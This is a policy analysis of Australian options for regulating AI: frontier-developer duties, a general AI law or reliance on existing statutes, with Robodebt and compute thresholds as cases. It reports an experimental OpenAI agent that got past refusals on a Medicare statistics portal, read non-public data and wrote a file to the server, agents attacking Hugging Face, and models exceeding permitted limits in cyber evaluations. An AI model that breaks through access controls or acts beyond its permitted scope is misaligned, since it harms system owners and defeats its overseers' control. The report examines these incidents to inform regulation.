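After ministers announced the frontier duties, critics writing in The Conversation argued that most harmful AI systems are small and specialised, so a law on frontier companies would miss them. They also argued that the new list left out most of the 2024 guardrails.

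The second complaint can be checked against the six duties as Piper Alderman set them out. Publishing a safety framework and managing serious risks correspond fairly closely to the first two guardrails. The security controls match half of the third, but not the part about data. Independent evaluation overlaps with the guardrails on testing and conformity assessment. The other five of the ten guardrails have no clear counterpart: human oversight, informing users, a way to challenge results, sharing information along the supply chain, and keeping records for third parties. "Most" is therefore fair if partial matches count as missing, but otherwise a slight exaggeration.

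The gaps matter most to people like the rejected job applicants, who would want to know that software had scored them and be able to dispute the score. These protections would mostly have to come from recruiters and banks, so it isn't surprising that a list of duties for frontier developers omits them. The critics' stronger argument is that no other bill contains them either.

None of the ten headings in the 2024 list of guardrails mentions reporting incidents to the Government, which OpenAI was slow to do after the portal intrusion. A general law copied from the guardrails would have needed to add that duty.

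The claim about small systems is probably true as a count, if only because there are so many more of them, but that does not show that they cause most of the harm, or the worst of it.

### Whether frontier rules can come first

The best reply to the critics is that Parliament can pass a frontier law in 2027 and rules on high-risk uses afterwards. None of the six duties would prevent this. Starting with frontier models also makes sense if the law is weakest there. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), which drew on the 64-expert stress test, argued that existing regulators have most AI risks under control but that the national-security risks of general-purpose AI lack adequate safeguards. Two and a half years of consultation and expert advice on the comprehensive approach had produced no Act.

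The critics can answer that "afterwards" may never arrive, because ministers have limited attention and regulators have limited budgets. Henry Fraser, of the law school at Queensland University of Technology, gave them plenty of material in July 2026, when he went through the Government's new list of AI safety priorities and found mostly old promises:

- The royal commission into Robodebt, an automated welfare-debt scheme, recommended regulating automated decisions in government in July 2023. Three years later the framework was still a priority, not a law.
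- The Attorney-General had committed to consult on a second round of privacy reform as far back as 2024, and it was still pending.
- The Government promised a digital duty of care in late 2024 and had been consulting on the legislation since 2025.

Funding is also limited. Fraser put the Australian AI Safety Institute's budget at $29.9 million over four years, or about $7.5 million a year, and thought it too small for the range of work the Government expected. If the Institute must also support a frontier regulator, it could have less time for the systems that banks and employers already use.

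This record is weaker evidence for the critics than it looks, because every one of these delays began before ministers proposed the frontier duties, so the duties cannot have caused them. The Government neglected rules on use when it had no frontier bill to distract it, and might well do so again if it abandoned the bill. The record does show that a promise to regulate uses later is unreliable without a date.

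A frontier-first law could also skew the Government's evidence about AI harms. Frontier companies would have to report incidents, but the maker of a hiring program would not. After a few years the Government would have many reports about frontier models and very few about hiring programs, and it could easily mistake a lack of reports for a lack of harm.

The next year or two should give some indication of who is right. The timing argument will have held up if bills on the digital duty of care, privacy and automated government decisions reach Parliament at about the same time as the frontier bill, or soon after. Another delay would be harder to interpret because these reforms were already late. There would be clearer evidence that the frontier work had displaced them if, for example, a budget paid for the new regulator by cutting funding for the privacy or online safety regulators, or the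 Institute stopped examining everyday systems. The most relevant reform for the job applicants is the one on algorithmic bias, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, part of the National AI Plan, described only as under consideration.

Australia needs the missing guardrails less if people wrongly rejected by hiring software can find out what happened and win complaints or court cases under discrimination law. The case for a general law is much stronger if they cannot even find out that software made the decision. The Privacy Act's new transparency requirements for automated decisions may provide some early evidence of which is true.

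## The case for relying on existing law

People who want frontier duties and people who want a general AI law agree that Parliament should write new rules for AI. Others would start with Australia's existing laws, amend them where they fall short, and add AI-specific rules only if the amended laws prove inadequate. Few of them rule out such rules permanently.

### Finding the gap first

The fullest account of this approach is in the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), a report from the Government's independent economic advisers. For each possible harm, agencies would:

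1. work out how people use AI, or soon will, and how much this adds to the existing risk
2. check whether existing law covers the added risk, if necessary with clearer guidance or better enforcement
3. if it does not, amend that law or write a technology-neutral one, which targets the harm whatever tool causes it
4. write AI-specific rules only if the earlier steps cannot deal with the harm.

The Commission called this work a gap analysis and wanted the agencies that already know each field to do it urgently. One of its examples is sexual deepfakes, which AI made easy to produce. Parliament responded in 2024 by amending the Criminal Code to cover sexual images, real or fake, that people share without consent. Because the offence does not depend on AI, it will still apply if people start making such images some other way.

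Other gaps may need smaller changes. The word "manufacturer" in consumer law, for example, may need a clearer definition when several companies contribute to one AI product. Fraud is already illegal, so if AI makes it more common, the Commission would first try better enforcement or higher penalties.

The Commission's reasons are largely economic. It estimates that AI could add about $116 billion to Australia's GDP over a decade, although it admits considerable uncertainty, and it fears that heavy or unclear rules would discourage businesses from using the technology. Its main cautionary example is the European Union's privacy regulation, the GDPR. One study it cites found that half as many new apps entered the market after the GDPR took effect. However, the GDPR covers businesses of every kind that handle personal data, so it is a reasonable guide to the possible effects of a general AI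 law but a poor guide to those of rules for a few frontier developers.

The Commission objected that the 2024 guardrails were proposed without considering what existing law or new technology-neutral rules could do. It also said that they might have covered everyday tools such as ChatGPT, and that they regulated processes such as testing and record-keeping without directly preventing harm.

Many submitters worried that harm could occur while agencies were still reviewing their laws. The Human Technology Institute, which supported the guardrails, suggested a quick gap analysis alongside them. The Commission replied that nobody could design the guardrails properly without knowing how they would fit with other laws. That is a good answer for a law covering the whole economy, but it is less convincing for a severe risk that no agency is responsible for reviewing.

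### Support from the Government, the Coalition and industry

In August 2025, the law firm Allens noted in *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* that the Commission's interim report had recommended pausing the guardrails. In December the Department of Industry, Science and Resources gave similar reasons for setting them aside in the National AI Plan. It said Australia's laws were largely technology-neutral, regulators knew their own fields, and targeted changes would let the Government respond quickly. It also said businesses were unsure who was liable when AI went wrong, so explaining the existing rules might help them adopt AI.

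The plan separated upstream risks, which come from how developers build and train models, from downstream harms to people. Existing regulators would handle the harms, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would study the upstream risks. However, the Australian Government (2026) confirmed in its April reply to the Senate committee that the Institute would not be a regulator.

Two Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, had taken a similar position in 2024. In their *Dissenting report*, they did not necessarily oppose an AI Act, but wanted one only for gaps that amendments to existing laws could not fill. They argued that an Act would hurt productivity, which was barely growing. They also called the Government's inaction a disgrace, and quoted its admission that existing laws did not adequately prevent AI harms before they occurred. These positions are compatible, but the admission makes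 it seem more likely that an Act would be needed even under the senators' own test.

The Australian Information Industry Association's *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) focused more on definitions. The department had not said whether a use became high-risk by meeting one, several or all of its principles. If one was enough, the principles on human rights and on harm to society could cover uses with little real risk. The Association also opposed treating every general-purpose model as high-risk, and gave customer-service chatbots as a harmless example. It did support some new law, through a narrow version of the framework option that left the details to technical standards.

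Its own test was a "clear and imminent threat of harm". This would give most businesses more certainty, but it would exclude almost every frontier model still in training, because any harm depends on what the model or its users do later.

An article from the Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, called relying on older laws a "structural gamble". It said ministers had not explained how they would manage risks that affect privacy, employment, competition and national security at once.

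### What existing law does for lower-risk AI

Existing law works best when somebody in Australia uses AI for a known purpose. For example, if a recruiter's program marks down gaps in employment and this disadvantages women who took time off to raise children, discrimination law may already apply, whether the recruiter used AI or a spreadsheet. The applicant's difficulty is finding out what happened and proving it.

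The Privacy Act's new transparency duty should help a little. Organisations that use personal information in automated decisions with significant effects will have to describe those decisions in their privacy policies. A job applicant could then learn that a recruiter uses software to assess candidates, but not why the software rejected her. The Senate committee had wanted people to have a right to request meaningful information about how such decisions are made.

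Existing law protects ordinary customers better. A Treasury review found that buyers of AI products have the same protections as buyers of anything else, and suggested only minor clarifications. The eSafety Commissioner can enforce industry codes on harmful online material. Enterprise agreements and awards must require employers to consult staff about major workplace changes. Unions told the Productivity Commission that this requirement was inadequate for AI, but employers disagreed.

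Medical devices already have something close to a high-risk regime. A company generally has to satisfy the regulator before it supplies diagnostic software, and a 2025 review found the legislation largely appropriate for AI. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing was slightly less satisfied with existing law after a wider review of health care. Its report, *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), suggested that economy-wide safeguards such as the guardrails might help where gaps did exist. The Commission wanted ministers to pause the guardrails until this review and others were finished.

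The proposed digital duty of care would go further than the online safety codes. In *AI Consumer safety priorities*, ministers Wells, Rishworth and colleagues describe a duty on AI companies to build in safety and deal with potential harm in advance. They are also looking at consumer law on AI agents that shop for people. If Parliament passes most of the Government's planned reforms, the case for a separate high-risk Act will be weaker.

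### Testing existing law on a frontier model

Suppose an overseas company trains a model that can find and exploit flaws in the software of an Australian electricity network. The company has not released the model, nobody has attacked anything, and we assume that Australian statutes apply to the company. The table summarises what the main laws would probably require at this point, though a court might disagree with some of these readings.

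| Law | What it requires before an attack | Does it make the developer deal with the model's hacking ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal Code | People must not make or supply data with the intention of committing a computer offence | Only if the developer intends an offence |
| Privacy Act | Organisations must secure the personal information they hold | No, the duty concerns the developer's own data |
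| Consumer law | Sellers must not mislead buyers, and must meet any product safety standards | Probably not, but it must not lie about the model's safety |
| Online safety law | Online services must follow codes on harmful material | Probably not, because the codes are mainly about content |
| Critical infrastructure law | Operators of important assets must manage risks to them | No, the duty falls on the electricity company |
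| Work health and safety law | Businesses must manage risks to people's health and safety from their work | Possibly in theory, but the argument is a stretch |
| Corporations law | Directors must take reasonable care in running the company | Only indirectly, because directors owe the duty to the company |
| Medical device rules | Suppliers must meet safety requirements for medical products | No, the model is not a medical device |

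The Government's April list of economy-wide laws also includes administrative, intellectual property, competition, workplace relations and anti-discrimination law. These are even less relevant to a model's ability to attack a computer network.

Work health and safety law is the existing law closest in form to frontier AI regulation, because it requires businesses to look for hazards before anyone is hurt and can protect people who are not their workers. But if a stranger later used a model to attack an electricity network, the injury would come from the stranger's actions, not from the developer's workplace.

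Criminal law has a different weakness. It usually depends on what a person intended or knew, but a developer can train a dangerous model without wanting anyone to commit a crime. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke made the same point when he said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

The June intrusion into the Medicare statistics portal does not settle how far criminal law reaches. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's version of a press report, states that the agent broke no current law. But it also reports that the Australian Federal Police said they had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime, which would mean the law has not been tested.

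The Rapid Review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, and agencies will consider it. As Information Age described it, a company would commit the offence if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The threat of prosecution might make companies more careful during training, but prosecutors could act only after the harm. It is also unclear whether the offence would apply if a person carried out an attack using the model's advice.

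There is better evidence of a gap in reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic told Parliament in October that they could currently choose whether to disclose breaches by their agents, according to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*.

The digital duty of care is the most promising of the pending laws because it would apply before harm occurs. But the Government has described it as a way to make products safer for Australian users. People who lose power in a cyber attack may never have used the product, and a model still in training has no users. Unless the bill is broader than that description, the developer in this example would still have no clear duty to look for the dangerous ability, warn anyone about it or guard the model.

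### Why the Government changed its position

In April 2026 the Government said that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. The July announcement of mandatory standards was a large change. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that a new Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department would draft the standards. But Albanese said he did not want to "legislate for every possible eventuality or risk", according to Capital Brief's *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year*. He worried that Australia would miss out on investment.

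The portal intrusion gave ministers a specific failure to fix. In November Albanese called its direct effects minor but said the law needed to get ahead of a fast-changing world and, in some cases, catch up with it. Burke added that the time between a software flaw being detected and being exploited had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. If he is right, a law that only punishes attackers afterwards is less useful than it was. The same figures also support the simpler response of making agencies repair their systems faster.

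This was less of a reversal than it looks, because the National AI Plan had promised "decisive action" where frontier systems made it necessary, and ministers still rely mainly on general laws for everything below the frontier. The Government released the Rapid Review's recommendations but not the full report, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether officials reviewed existing statutes before recommending new rules.

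### Whether the Commission's test allows a frontier tier

The test probably does allow an AI-specific law for the cyber attack example, because existing law leaves a gap and a technology-neutral law would be hard to write. Parliament could place duties on anyone who makes a tool capable of a serious cyber attack, but those duties would also cover security firms that break into clients' systems to find weaknesses. To exclude these firms, Parliament would probably have to limit the duties to makers of powerful general-purpose models, which would make the law specific to AI.

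The Commission accepts that technology-neutral law sometimes fails. It gives the example of cars, which must meet Australian design rules before anyone can import them, because general laws could not adequately control the danger from defective vehicles. A frontier model is similar in some ways, because a company overseas designs it, the buyer cannot inspect it properly, and a fault can injure people who did not buy it.

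The Commission's objection to regulating processes is also weaker here. Most of the six proposed duties concern process, but the outcome they are meant to prevent could be a disaster, and a law that applied only after it happened would be too late.

One difficulty is that the Commission's test allows AI-specific rules only for "use cases of AI". Helping somebody attack an electricity network is clearly a use, but a model breaking into a website during training is harder to describe that way, because nobody has put it to use yet. The website incident, which persuaded ministers to act, therefore fits the test less well than the hypothetical attack does. The Commission would need to begin with how companies train models as well as how people use them.

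Even then, each duty would need its own justification. There is a good case for requiring independent evaluation and security controls during training, since no general law seems to require either. Incident reporting may not need a separate category for frontier models. Parliament could require any company whose software breaks into somebody else's computer system to tell the owner promptly. That rule would have covered OpenAI in June without a legal definition of a frontier model.

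## Whether serious harm comes from the model or from its use

Almost every harm from AI requires both a capable system and someone's decision to run it, so asking whether the model or its use caused the harm is rarely useful. A more precise question is whether the developer or the deployer could have prevented the harm at a lower cost, counting lost benefits as well as money. Scholars of law and economics call this party the cheapest cost avoider, and often argue that the law should place the duty there. Lost benefits count because a developer could prevent every misuse of a model by deleting it, but that would also prevent every good use.

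It also matters how many people would have to act. If a fault in one model affects 5,000 businesses, one repair by the developer is probably cheaper than 5,000 workarounds. If 4,999 businesses use the model safely and one connects it to its payroll without any checks, that business can fix the problem for less than the developer can. Sometimes the owner of a computer that somebody attacks can prevent the harm for less than either the developer or the deployer.

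### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental agent to research how much governments spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). OpenAI had not released the agent but used it for internal training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of its public models, so there was no customer and no separate deployer.

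The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an old website where Services Australia publishes totals on health spending. When the site refused some of its requests, the agent got past the controls. Reports give two dates because this happened on 18 June in the United States, which was early morning on 19 June in eastern Australia.

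The agent read non-public statistics, the names of internal files and parts of the site's program files and settings. It also wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials. According to an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News, the information the agent took has since become public.

In September Albanese named three other Australian sites that OpenAI's models might have interacted with. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said those interactions appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. That now looks too hopeful, because Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the New South Wales premier said an agent had accessed a research database at one of the three, the state's crime statistics office.

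OpenAI did not notice the Medicare intrusion for nearly eight weeks. After its agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, the company searched billions of training and evaluation runs for other misbehaviour. By 12 August it had found the intrusion, but it took another month to tell anyone in Canberra. OpenAI explained the delay by saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

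The notice arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September, in a mailbox that Services Australia keeps for the public to report security flaws. Information Age reconstructed the next nine days from emails that the Government tabled in Parliament on 23 November. The agency's cyber security team found the message in its daily check almost 36 hours later. The team confirmed the flaw on 15 September and rated the incident as low impact. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) learned of it that afternoon, and Services Australia took the portal offline at 6 pm. The Prime Minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute did not hear of it until 19 September.

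The Government closed the portal 88 days after the intrusion. For the first 54 days, apparently nobody knew what had happened. OpenAI then knew for 29 days before it sent the email, and the Government took another five days to close the portal.

Albanese then ordered the Rapid Review. Its official title, in the *Terms of Reference* from the Prime Minister's department (PM&C), describes a review of "Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident". This suggests that officials were examining the Government's conduct as well as OpenAI's, and the 18 recommendations that ministers released on 10 November fit that reading. Some concern AI companies, including the one on reporting deadlines and the proposed "failure to prevent" offence. Others, according to EconoTimes, would have the Government train its staff in AI, strengthen basic cyber defences and leave fewer systems reachable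 from the internet. Agencies responsible for national crisis plans have until the end of 2026 to report on how AI could affect the hazards in those plans.

### What a frontier law could have changed

A reporting deadline could have removed most of the 29 days, but none of the first 54 days. If the law had also named a recipient staffed around the clock, it could have saved some of the Government's five days.

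A duty to contain models in training might have helped with the first 54 days. OpenAI's Jason Kwon told the parliamentary inquiry that new monitoring had enabled the company to tell the New South Wales Government about another improper access within 48 hours. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that OpenAI could have had such monitoring in place in June. The company added it within months without an Australian law requiring it. A supporter of frontier duties would answer that OpenAI acted only after an attack on another company and a complaint from a prime minister, and that a law would also cover developers that have not yet had such an incident.

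OpenAI could not have contained the agent simply by disconnecting it from the internet, because the agent needed the internet for its research. Monitoring therefore had to distinguish an ordinary search from a break-in. In this case, the agent was refused several times before it got through, which was a usable clue.

A law that applied only from release would not have covered the incident. Reports describe the agent both as a model in training and as one under internal evaluation, so a law that covered training but not testing might not have applied either. Piper Alderman reports that the November announcement referred to "all stages of development and deployment", which seems wide enough to cover both.

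No duty on frontier developers would have repaired the portal. Its weakness was also there for a human hacker, or for an agent from a company too small for the law to cover. The Government has started on this separately. The minister responsible for Services Australia asked for the portal's data to move to a better-protected site, and iTnews' *Home Affairs orders gov-wide 'legacy' system stocktake within six months* reports a wider check of old systems. (A separate iTnews headline says that the agent accessed "credentials" through the portal, which contradicts OpenAI's notice. If the headline is right, the intrusion was more serious than the Government first thought.)

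In another episode in October, international security researchers used AI to find vulnerabilities in a popular programming language, and the Government took down several websites and patched them urgently, according to Information Age. This involved people using AI, not a developer losing control of a model in training. The researchers were trying to help, but someone with worse intentions might have found the same flaws, and the websites would have needed the same repairs.

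Services Australia could probably have prevented the June intrusion most cheaply, by retiring an old website and publishing the data elsewhere. But OpenAI was best placed to prevent incidents of this kind cheaply. Its agents reached several Australian government sites as well as Hugging Face, and it would be unreasonable to expect the owner of every old website in the world to prepare for one company's training runs. Lawmakers have to consider this kind of incident, not just one break-in, so the Medicare case supports duties on developers, though it also supports spending money on old government computers.

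The Hugging Face attack supports the same conclusion, because there was again no outside deployer who could have stepped in. OpenAI says that an internal-only research model was the main cause, and that the models involved were running with reduced safeguards during security tests.

Responsibility is harder to assign when outsiders do the testing. OpenAI has disclosed other incidents in which its models reached the public internet during cyber evaluations run by third parties. One of those parties was the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which reviewed 122 of its test runs and found 19 actions outside the permitted limits, spread over 10 of the runs. In such cases the tester sets up the environment and decides what it connects to, so the tester may be better able than the developer to prevent an escape. The November plan would require independent evaluation, which would probably lead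 to more testing of this sort. A law that requires outside evaluation of the most dangerous models should also set rules for how evaluators contain those models.

### Robodebt

Robodebt shows how much harm a government can do with very little technology. Between 2015 and 2019 the federal government used the automated scheme to claim that it had overpaid welfare recipients. The scheme relied mainly on income averaging, which spread a person's yearly income from tax office records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time.

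Suppose a student earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and lived on welfare payments for the other half. Averaging her $26,000 over the year gives $1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights in which she truthfully reported earning nothing. The system would flag her as having hidden income and owing the Government money.

When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about $1.7 billion, raised against roughly 433,000 people. The Government had collected about $750 million of this. By comparison, nobody has identified anyone whose private information the agent took in the Medicare incident.

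A legal threshold based on training compute, cost or capability would not have covered Robodebt, because the scheme used no AI model. Its averaging was a single division that any spreadsheet can do. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* recounts that the Royal Commission into the scheme described a set of business rules that could not depart from specific, defined actions.

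The Government both designed and used the scheme, so it was the developer and the deployer. It could easily have prevented the harm by checking that averaging was lawful, or by asking for payslips and having a person review them before demanding money. The Commission blamed the suppression of concerns and a lack of care and skill in the design, and a better computer would not have fixed these problems.

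The Commission's 57 recommendations included a body with power to audit automated decisions, a clear way for people to challenge those decisions, and public access to the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. In its *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024), the Senate committee urged the Government to act on the recommendations about automated decisions.

Robodebt, which supporters of a general AI law often cite, only partly supports their case. The scheme applied fixed rules written by programmers, which may not count as AI, so a law on high-risk AI could have missed it unless the law also covered simple automation. A law on automated government decisions would have covered it more directly. Robodebt is also a problem for those who would rely on existing law, because the scheme ran for about four years even though the debts were already unlawful.

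The Royal Commission also warned that future schemes with more sophisticated AI could be worse, because they would work faster and on a larger scale, and people would find it harder to see what had gone wrong. If an agency built a scheme like Robodebt on a frontier model, the model's developer would have duties under the November plan, but the agency would still decide to send the letters.

### How far dangerous capability is confined to the leading models

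Imposing duties on a few developers prevents more harm if theirs are the only dangerous models. The evidence from 2026 is mixed and mostly about hacking.

On 30 April ASD (2026) published guidance that drew on UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. On individual hacking tasks, Mythos was not dramatically better than earlier frontier models. But it was the first to link those tasks into a complete intrusion by itself, which, at least in April, was a real difference between the leading model and the rest. On some runs it finished a 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

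The simulated network was an easy target because it had no defenders, no software watching individual machines and no alerts. When the testers divided the network into separate parts or made it more complex, the model often got stuck and needed further guidance. But it kept improving as the testers gave it more computing power, and they saw no plateau. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since, so the April results are better read as a minimum for what current models can do.

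ASD said, however, that researchers had already used inexpensive open-weight models to reproduce many of Mythos's techniques for finding software vulnerabilities, and that nobody should assume attackers will be many months behind. Reproducing a technique is easier than inventing one, and ASD did not say how often these models succeeded or how much help they had. A law covering only the leading developers would still leave much of this ability unregulated.

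In a mid-2026 follow-up, ASD (2026) described the software around the model, which it called a harness. A harness plans the work, gives the model tools, checks its results and can coordinate many models at once. According to ASD, a well-built harness can matter as much as the model inside it, and mid-tier models in a good harness can perform comparably to the best models. It cited recent results on benchmarks such as CyberGym, which tests how well AI can handle real software vulnerabilities.

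ASD's examples support this claim less strongly than its summary does. Microsoft's harness, MDASH, coordinates more than 100 specialised agents, but they run on frontier models, so its success is little evidence of how well mid-tier models would perform. Other harnesses on the list are open-source, and people can adapt them or use them with widely available tools. ASD was also writing to persuade defenders that they could protect themselves without the most expensive models, and it had consulted Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others. The claim may still be right, but it would be useful to compare strong and weak models in the same harness.

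If ASD is right, a frontier law would have a gap no matter where Parliament set the threshold. For example, a firm could combine three ordinary models in an excellent harness and produce a system as good at hacking as a frontier model. None of the models' developers would have frontier duties, and neither would the firm, because it did not train a model.

UK AISI's review of its own test runs gives a little evidence in the other direction. Of the 19 actions outside the permitted limits, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The review found no such actions in the runs that involved neither model, which made up at least 44 of the 122. This fits the idea that overreaching is mainly a problem with the most capable models. The evidence is weak, though, because most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent.

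The ability to find flaws therefore seems to be spreading quickly, while the ability to carry out long attacks without human help was, at last report, more concentrated among the leading models. Frontier duties look most useful against agents that carry out whole intrusions unaided, including intrusions nobody asked for. They are less useful against a criminal who wants help with one step. Against that threat, ASD recommends fairly ordinary precautions, such as patching promptly and exposing fewer systems to the internet. AI can also help defenders find flaws to patch. Mozilla reported that a single release of its Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos had found.

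### Which harms each side can prevent

The table gives a rough judgement of who could prevent each kind of harm most cheaply. Several rows could change as the technology does.

| Harm | Who could prevent it most cheaply | Would duties on frontier developers help? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent in training breaks into a website | The developer, by monitoring and restricting it | Yes |
| A model escapes during an outside evaluation | The tester, with the developer's help | Partly, if the duties extend to testers |
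| A criminal attacks a network with a model rented over the internet | The developer, by refusing requests and closing accounts, and the network's owner | Yes, if the model is a frontier model |
| A criminal does the same with a downloaded model and a good harness | Usually the network's owner | Only before the model's release, and only if it is a frontier model |
| Hiring software marks down people who took time off to raise children | The recruiter and the software's maker | No |
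| An agency sends out unlawful automated debts | The agency | No |

Future incidents could strengthen any of the three positions, but simply counting them would mislead, because a developer that never searched for cases would have none to report, just like one that searched and found none. OpenAI found the Australian intrusions because it looked for them. Infobae reported that Anthropic told the inquiry it had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites.

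The case for frontier duties would be stronger if unreleased models from several developers caused harm that no deployer could have stopped, and weaker models did not behave the same way. The Australian AI Safety Institute could test the second condition by putting a copy of the old Medicare portal on a closed network, giving models of different sizes the same question about skin medicines, and seeing which of them broke in. A frontier threshold would make sense if only the most capable models did, but it would miss much of the danger if a weaker open-weight model in a good harness also broke in.

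The strongest evidence for a general law would be a series of recent cases in which businesses and agencies in different fields harmed people with inexpensive systems. Robodebt is too old and too simple to justify such a law on its own.

People who would rely on existing law need evidence that ordinary measures work, such as regulators penalising careless deployers within months, or agents trying and failing to enter repaired government systems. The check of old systems is due by March 2027, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. If agencies then fix what they find and intrusions by AI agents become rare, the Medicare incident will look more like the result of a neglected website. If agents keep getting into well-maintained systems, it will be much harder to argue that better maintenance is enough.

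## Drawing the line by training compute

Foreign lawmakers who single out frontier models have mostly identified them by training compute. The usual thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). The 2024 guardrails paper mentioned both, but ministers adopted neither in November 2026.

### Estimating training compute

A language model learns from text that its developer has split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, then roughly twice as much work to adjust the parameters. That makes about six operations per parameter per token, which gives a widely used rule of thumb:

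Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The formula counts active parameters because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with 49 billion active parameters needs about 294 billion operations per token. It would cross 10^25 FLOP after about 34 trillion tokens and 10^26 after about 340 trillion. A developer aiming for 10^26 would probably build a larger model instead of looking for ten times as much text.

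Developers can also calculate training compute from the hardware they use. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations in a little over five weeks. Real training runs take longer because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other.

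Lawmakers like training compute partly because a developer can estimate it before training begins, so duties can apply during development. It also lets a law set one threshold instead of two, because it combines the size of a model with the amount of training data, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) point out.

Developers also won't cross a high line by accident, because training at that scale is expensive. Heim and Koessler put the cost of chips for the final training run at about US$7 million for 10^25 operations and US$70 million for 10^26, not counting staff or earlier experiments. It is also hard to avoid a compute line while keeping a model's full abilities. A developer that cuts compute to stay under the line will normally end up with a weaker model, unless it also finds a better method, whereas one that trains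 a model to do badly on a regulator's test could still sell its full abilities to customers.

### The lines in Europe, California and South Korea

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer can argue at the same time that the model is not among the most capable. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. If it disagrees, they apply from when the model met the threshold, so a developer gains nothing by arguing just to delay them. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

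A company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and those duties cover only the modification. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it should use a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk, according to the law firm Freshfields. These limits don't apply to the original developer. *EU Commission* (2025), a note by the law firm Orrick, explains that anything the developer later does to its own model counts as part of the same model.

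The one-third rule sets an oddly high threshold for modifications to very large models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok-3. Another company could modify Grok-3 using 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, 15 times the amount that triggers the presumption for a new model, and normally still not count as a developer.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised set of data), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by stopping just short of it and continuing the training later. The Act is less clear about a small firm that lightly adjusts another company's model. On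 one reading, the firm's total includes all the compute used to train the original model. This is less of a problem in practice because California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with large revenues.

South Korea also uses 10^26. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and leaves the figure to a presidential decree.

None of these numbers marks a known point at which models become dangerous. Hooker (2024) complained in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a lower or higher number. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which Donald Trump has since revoked, used 10^26 when no developer had officially reported training a model with that much compute. The order was meant for future models, whereas the EU's lower threshold already covered a few existing ones.

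In an Australian law, the wording around the compute threshold may matter as much as the threshold itself. If OpenAI made the prototype that entered the Medicare portal by further training a model already above the threshold, the European rule on a developer's own modifications would treat the two as one model. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before release. If Parliament copied that exception, OpenAI could argue that the prototype was exempt.

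### How many models are above each line

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many publicly released models would exceed each compute threshold. They projected that the world's AI compute would grow about fourfold a year, and assumed that developers would use 30 to 40 per cent of it to train models for release. They divided that share among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their middle estimates of the total number of models above each threshold by the end of each year, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

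| Training compute | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning checked the method against 2020 to 2023, and the real counts fell inside their ranges every time. However, they had built the method using data from the same years, which weakens the test.

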